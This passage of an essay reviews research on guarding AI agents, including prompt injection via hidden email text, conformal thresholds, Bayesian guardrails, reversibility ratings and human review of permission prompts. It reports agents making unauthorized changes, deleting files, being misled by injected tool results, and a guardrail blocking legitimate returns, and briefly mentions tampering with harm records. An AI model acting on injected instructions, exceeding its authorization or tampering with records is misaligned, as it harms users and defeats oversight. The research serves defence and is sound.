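An agent can stay within an overall budget and still fail often in a rare but dangerous part of an action. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is paying an invoice when an email contains hidden text meant to change the account number. A call to a payment tool has several arguments, such as the account and the amount. Text from an email may reasonably influence the body of a reply, but it should not determine where money goes.

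In the tests, arguments that specify a target, such as a recipient or an account, made up about 12% of all arguments. If all violations occurred in these arguments, an overall violation limit of 1% would allow 0.01 / 0.12, or about 8%, of them to be wrong. On one benchmark, a system with a 10% limit had an overall violation rate of only 2.9% but let through every target argument that attackers had changed.

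Rahman and colleagues therefore applied conformal risk control separately to each type of argument. With a 1% limit on violations for targets, the measured rate was 0.0–0.3%, depending on which of six language models ran the agent. This test used a strong detector of attacker influence (AUROC 0.93) that had access to the attacker's text. With a 2% limit and a weaker detector that didn't need that text (AUROC 0.71), violations also stayed at or below 0.3%. Detector quality mainly affected how much useful work the agent could still do.

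A separate guarantee for each argument type requires enough calibration examples of that type. Target arguments had 145–531 examples per model, enough for a 1% budget. Credentials, such as passwords, had at most 22, and the smallest budget the method could guarantee for them averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model. The researchers pooled credentials with targets and commands, so the guarantee covers the group as a whole but not credentials alone.

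Across the six models, the protection reduced successful attacks from 39.7% to zero, but task success fell from 35.1% to 9.9% when the system rejected flagged calls. When it instead restored the suspicious arguments to trusted values, task success was 25.2%. These figures come from replaying recorded runs, so they don't show whether an agent could have recovered from a block and finished the task another way.

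Much of the benefit came from setting a separate threshold for each type, not from the conformal method. When the researchers tested the unchanged thresholds on new attacks and models, ordinary thresholds for each type also met the budget every time. When they recalibrated on the new data, conformal risk control met the budget more often than ordinary thresholds did, in 97.5% of tests compared with 89.4%.

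### Guarantees at every moment of a stream

Some operators need a limit that holds throughout a system's use. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a hospital that runs its own medical assistant and updates it every week. The hospital's contract allows at most 5% of the released answers to fail an automatic check, such as a dosage check. A 5% average failure rate across many hospitals would not satisfy the contract, nor would a rate that fell to 5% only after a bad first month.

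The method tests each possible threshold with an imaginary bet that its failure rate is below the budget. The balance starts at 1. With a budget of 5% and a stake of 0.5, each answer within the threshold that passes the check multiplies the balance by 1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 1.025, and each one that fails multiplies it by 1 − 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.525. If the true failure rate is always at or above 5%, the chance that the balance ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A balance of 20 is good evidence that the threshold is safe, no matter when the operator looks at it.

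Reaching a balance of 20 takes 122 passes in a row, and each failure takes about 26 more passes to offset. Testing several thresholds at once requires a higher balance for each. The system uses the loosest threshold that has reached the required balance, and releases nothing until at least one threshold has reached it.

Unlike basic conformal risk control, this limits the failure rate among released answers, and with high probability the limit holds at all times. The limit is the budget plus an allowance that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of releases. If the allowance were exactly 1/√N, it would be 10 percentage points after 100 releases and 1 point after 10,000. The guarantee could therefore be much weaker than the hospital's 5% early on.

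The method also requires an automatic check of every answer, scores that are higher for riskier answers, and limits on how quickly the safe threshold changes. Khosravi and Huo compared ten methods on medical, legal, financial and scientific tasks, and theirs was the only one that met their validity standard and kept releasing answers in every test. The method does not protect against harms that the automatic check misses.

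### Harm from combined steps

When each step has its own guarantee, the guarantee for the whole task gets weaker as the task gets longer. As Li explains, if each of three steps has an error rate of up to 10%, the chance of at least one error can be as high as 30%. The operator can instead set an error budget for the whole task and divide it among the steps, but a 1% budget split evenly over 50 steps leaves 0.02% for each. Conformal risk control would then need at least 4,999 past cases per step to allow any action.

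Calibrating on whole tasks avoids this division. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) proves that the usual guarantee holds when complete runs are exchangeable, even if the steps within each run depend on one another. A 1% budget then requires at least 99 complete runs. Scoring the whole run can also reveal moderate risks that add up across steps.

*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia et al., 2026) describes an agent that reads a private certificate, copies part of it into a note and later emails the note to an outsider. A check on the email alone may miss the leak. The G-CARB system records harmful events over the whole run and counts the run as harmful if any occur before it stops the agent. It then applies the usual formula to runs instead of steps.

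They tested this on 984 recorded runs from each of two language models, in which tool results sometimes contained malicious instructions. For comparison, they calibrated a second threshold on the share of harmful steps. This threshold kept that share within the budget, but in three of the four settings reported, 13.3% or 22.5% of runs still contained a harmful event, the same as with no safeguard. One harmful step in a run of 100 is 1% of the steps, but it can leak the whole certificate. Calibrating on runs kept the average share of harmful runs within the budget, though at strict budgets the system stopped almost every run.

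G-CARB also gives its scorer only the earlier steps that connect private data to the proposed action. This improved task completion at moderate budgets, but the same number of randomly chosen steps worked about as well. The connections mattered more in artificial tests, where they helped the system stop leaks without stopping unrelated work. The ledger counts only the kinds of harm the researchers defined in advance, and they had no independent check of its errors.

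Replaying recorded runs shows what a safeguard would do only if the safeguard gives the agent no feedback before stopping it. A warning or a request to try again can change what the agent does next. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that in such cases, records from an agent without the safeguard may not be enough to determine the trade-off between safety and usefulness. CORA's Diagnostician can tell the agent to reconsider, so its operators would need to test it on runs in which it was active.

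## Acting when the harm model itself may be wrong

A conformal threshold's guarantee holds only while new actions resemble those used to calibrate it. In an unfamiliar system, several explanations may fit everything an agent has seen but predict different results for its next action.

Suppose the file-deleting agent finds a folder that nobody has opened for three weeks. The folder may be abandoned, and deleting it would then have a 0.1% chance of causing a loss. A colleague may still use it occasionally, which makes the chance 2%. Or an automated report may still read it on some nights, which makes the chance 40%. The agent considers these explanations 70%, 25% and 5% likely, so the average chance of a loss is

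0.70 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.0257.

If the user considers a loss 19 times as bad as a needless interruption, the agent should ask when the probability of loss is above 5%. The average is below that, so an agent that uses it deletes the folder, which is the right decision if its probabilities are right. But more than three-quarters of the average comes from the least likely explanation, the automated report. If that explanation were 12% likely instead of 5%, the average would be 5.3% and the agent should ask.

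The average also doesn't show how useful another check would be. An agent that discovered the automated report would ask instead of deleting, which would save the equivalent of 7 interruptions (0.4 × 19 − 0.6). With a 5% chance of that discovery, the check is worth up to about a third of an interruption. Listing the scheduled jobs would probably take much less than that.

### The most alarming plausible theory

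In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a rule that depends less on the exact probabilities. They imagine a committee in which every member has a theory that fits the data and one unknown member is right. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority. Using the most worried member's estimate never understates the danger, but that member's theory may be one that the evidence has made very implausible.

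Their rule gives each theory a weight, which is its probability before the data (the prior) multiplied by how well it predicted the data, rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1. It then ranks the theories from most to least likely. Theory i stays in the plausible set if

w_i ≥ α × (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_i),

where α is a cut-off between 0 and 1. The system judges an action by the highest harm probability that any theory in the set gives. For the folder, the result depends almost entirely on α:

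| Cut-off α | Explanations that stay | Highest chance of a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.26 | Abandoned | 0.1% |
| Above 0.05, up to 0.26 | Abandoned, colleague | 2% |
| 0.05 or below | Abandoned, colleague, automated report | 40% |

With a 5% threshold, the agent asks only if α is 0.05 or below. With an α of 0.1, the rule meant to be cautious gives 2%, lower than the plain average of 2.6%, because it assigns no weight to the automated report.

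Comparing each theory with the more likely ones matters when there are many theories. If 100 theories each had a weight of 1%, a rule that dropped every theory below 10% would leave none. The rule in the paper would keep ten.

### What the bound guarantees

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm from any action never exceeds the highest chance under any theory in the plausible set. The data don't have to be exchangeable.

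The proof relies on the fact that one divided by the true theory's weight doesn't rise on average as data arrive. It therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever growing twentyfold, like the balance of the imaginary bets in the previous section. So there is at least a 95% chance that the true theory's weight never falls below a twentieth of its prior, in which case a small enough α keeps the theory in the set.

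If the three explanations for the folder had equal priors, a 95% guarantee would require an α below 0.05 / 3, or about 1.7%. The automated report, with a weight of 5%, would stay in the set, and the agent would have to ask. If the report would read the folder on one night in ten, and the other explanations predict no activity at night, then 11 more quiet nights would reduce the report's weight to 1.6% and the rule would drop it.

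Bengio and colleagues also prove that, in the simpler case where the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the true theory's weight approaches 1. After enough data, the system can use the theory with the highest product of weight and harm probability, and that theory won't understate the danger. The result doesn't specify how much data is enough, and an agent that changes its behavior as it learns doesn't produce independent draws from a fixed distribution.

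### The exploding machine

To test the rule, the researchers simulated a gambling machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten on/off features, and a hidden list determines which features add to the payout. The agent can see the features but has to learn the list from noisy payouts. The machine explodes if a payout exceeds a fixed limit, so the most rewarding levers are also the most dangerous. A game lasts up to 25 turns.

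Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and all are equally likely at the start. A guardrail blocks any lever whose estimated chance of an explosion is above a limit. Over 10,000 games, a very small α made the guardrail block almost every lever, so there were few explosions and little reward. With an α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. Values in between performed much like the plain average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions.

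The guarantee helps little in choosing between these settings. With 1,024 equally likely theories, 95% confidence requires an α below about 0.00005, and above about 0.001 the bound gives no guarantee. In practice, larger values of α still overestimated the danger more often than the bound requires, but this was because of the less dangerous levers. For levers with a true 50% chance of exploding, a large α usually made the estimate too low.

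Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions when its limit was 10% per turn. Taking a 10% risk 25 times leads to an explosion 93% of the time.

### When no theory is right

In the experiment, the true list was always among the theories. Outside a simulation, this is the assumption most likely to fail. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a learner that considers only two theories, both wrong. To use my own numbers, one theory could be that the coin lands heads 90% of the time, and the other that it does so 10% of the time. Each toss then multiplies or divides the odds between them by nine. Two more heads than tails make the learner 99% sure of the first theory, and a later run of tails makes it just as sure of the second. It keeps switching between the two, however many tosses it sees.

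An agent that has never considered that staging and the live service might share a volume has the same problem, and no cut-off will help. Adding more theories makes this less likely but worsens the second difficulty, that the rule blocks too much. A theory may match every observation so far and still predict that the next action will be a disaster. The theory can't lose weight until the agent takes that action, which the rule prevents. The paper leaves this problem open and suggests that a mentor could demonstrate safe actions.

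Some rival theories differ in how they define harm. "Harm occurred" and "the system recorded harm" predict the same data as long as the recording works, so that data can't show which is correct. A low α keeps both theories under consideration. If the correct theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the system can then avoid even the first attempt to tamper.

Computing the plausible set is also much harder than averaging over theories, and a neural network that approximates it will make errors of its own. An agent that proposes actions could learn to exploit those errors, which would be a more dangerous form of the optimizer's curse. Bengio and colleagues ask how to make sure this hasn't happened.

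### From a bound to a design

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would predict without pursuing goals. It would keep competing explanations of the data because ignoring them makes predictions overconfident. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the safety argument for this design. Their guardrail compares releasing an output with withholding it:

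increase = logit P(harm | release) − logit P(harm | withhold),

where logit means log-odds. It withholds the output if the increase reaches a threshold. If harm has a 2.6% chance with the output and 0.2% without it, the increase is about 2.6.

This rule averages over theories rather than using the most alarming plausible one. It also measures proportional changes, so a rise from 1% to about 9% gets the same score as a rise from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, unless the designer sets a floor under small probabilities. A threshold based on expected harm would treat those two cases very differently. The comparison also assumes that withholding an action is safe, which isn't always true for a car in moving traffic.

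The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that lets through too much added risk even with the guardrail. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar errors, multiplied by how much training could increase that share. The researchers argue that both factors are small because a serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates, and training never rewards a predictor for what its answers cause. They acknowledge that neither factor can be calculated directly in practice.

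The theorem applies to predictors that depart from the honest answer. It doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data, or show whether the honest answer accounts for the relevant dangers. For example, an honest predictor given no evidence of the automated report could still underestimate the risk of deleting the folder.

### Actions that can be undone

An agent can avoid some of these difficulties by choosing actions that people can reverse. If the deleted folder stays in the trash for 48 hours, a mistake might be only as bad as one needless interruption, which raises the threshold from 5% to 50%. Under all three explanations, the chance of a loss is below 50%, so the agent can go ahead without knowing which is right.

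Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' tools into five classes:

| Class | Recovery | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing to undo | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A further action reaches an acceptable result at a known cost | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
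| R4 | Irreversible, including disclosure to outsiders | Never act alone |

Unknown tools count as R4. The researchers' register covers 536 tools, of which 62% are R0 and 21% are R4. These ratings are drafts. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had suggested, only 75 of the new ratings matched the register and 67 were higher. Much of the disagreement was about what to count, such as the possibility that someone outside had noticed a change.

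The classes didn't reduce the number of interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs with a guard that also treats sending data out as irreversible once the agent has read any data. In the 29 runs where they could match a successful attack to an action, the guard would have stopped every such action. A simpler rule that asks before any change would have stopped 18, and the whole difference came from the guard counting web requests as a possible leak. In 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have interrupted 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times. Of the 770 harmless runs that had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without an interruption.

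A judgment that an action is reversible is also a prediction, and it can be wrong. In tests, restoring a saved copy of a file always erased the changes a colleague had made since. Merging the two versions kept the colleague's work if it was in a separate paragraph, but a person had to resolve the conflict if the same line had changed in both. Reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

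*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses software to search for a way to undo each change before the agent makes it. People first list which tools reverse which others, how sure they are, and how much value the reversal would lose. A cancellation that they are 90% confident in and that loses 15% of the value scores 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765. A sequence of steps gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks anything below 0.80.

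POLAR was tested with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Average task reward rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. On airline tasks, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four models but fell for the two that had done best without POLAR. On retail tasks, it fell for five of the six models, by as much as 0.24. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges there, which are legitimate customer requests.

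The airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. One version recognized only exact reversals, and the airline list contained none, so that version blocked nearly every change. It still gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method in a separate run, presumably because the right response to many airline requests is to leave the booking alone. Nobody labeled the blocked actions as harmful or harmless, so these rewards don't measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

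### Penalties for side effects

Older research tried to make agents careful during training. Kang and colleagues describe systems from 2017 and 2021 that learned to estimate whether an agent could return to an earlier state. Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability, in a paper they revised in 2019, subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward when an action cuts off states it could otherwise have reached:

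penalty = β × average over states s of max(0, R_inaction(s) − R_action(s)).

R measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the agent can reach state s after doing nothing or after acting, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a robot could reach ten states, and the vase is intact in five of them. A shortcut that breaks the vase makes those five unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5 × β. If the shortcut is worth 0.2 and β is 1, the robot goes around the vase.

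A penalty for making states unreachable can cover harms that nobody thought of, because the designer doesn't have to list valuable objects such as vases. But it needs a model of which states are reachable, and that model can be wrong. It also counts every state equally, so losing a scratch file could matter as much as losing a customer record. Giving important states more weight would bring back the need to predict and value particular harms.

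*RLVP* (2026) rewards an agent for finishing the task and penalizes harmful steps along the way, such as deleting a database. On a benchmark with real shell commands, this reduced harmful actions about sixfold compared with rewarding only the outcome. The small model in that test rarely completed a task with either method, so the result may not apply to agents that complete tasks more often. The penalty also covers only actions that the environment can detect as destructive.

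Side effects remain common in stronger models. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was 38.8% when the trap was an ambiguous request and averaged 8.4% for the other kinds of trap. When a request is ambiguous, the model has good reason to ask the user, who knows what they meant.

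### When the person knows no more

Asking a person helps much less when the answer depends on something they can't see or don't check. Waymo's remote employee gave the wrong answer about a school bus, and a coding agent's user may know less about a command than the agent does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files. Gaps in human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't make the action's effect clear. For example, a prompt to run a setup script shows the script's name but not the code inside it.

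*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) similarly criticizes prompts that ask for permission without context, which leave users guessing. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action. This would help people save their attention for the few decisions they can't reverse.

More information doesn't guarantee a better decision. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to supervise a coding agent on short Python tasks. Participants could read the code, run it and question the agent. Some of the agent's solutions had a defect that the automatic checks missed, and the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at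 4 or 5 out of 5.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. A visible failure may have briefly made participants more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

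### Approving without looking

An Anthropic experiment with 1,053 testers suggests that people review permission prompts carelessly, especially late in a session. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but that rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if only one in 1,000 were dangerous.

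If a loss is 99 times as bad as a needless interruption, this decline raises the threshold for asking from 5.6% to 17%. An agent that asks about every small risk therefore makes its later questions less useful. An agent following a strict version of the Bayesian rule would have this problem if it passed every blocked action to a person.

People also switch off alarms that interrupt them too often, as Uber did when it delayed its car's emergency braking. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. It may work better to ask fewer questions and save them for larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, though they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

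Anthropic's command classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same experiment. Among real sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of those with the classifier and 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The testers in the experiment weren't working on their own projects and might have been more careful if they had been. Anthropic, which sells the product, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

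In most of the misses that Anthropic examined from its earlier tests, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had authorized it. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. A better harm estimate would probably not have prevented these errors.
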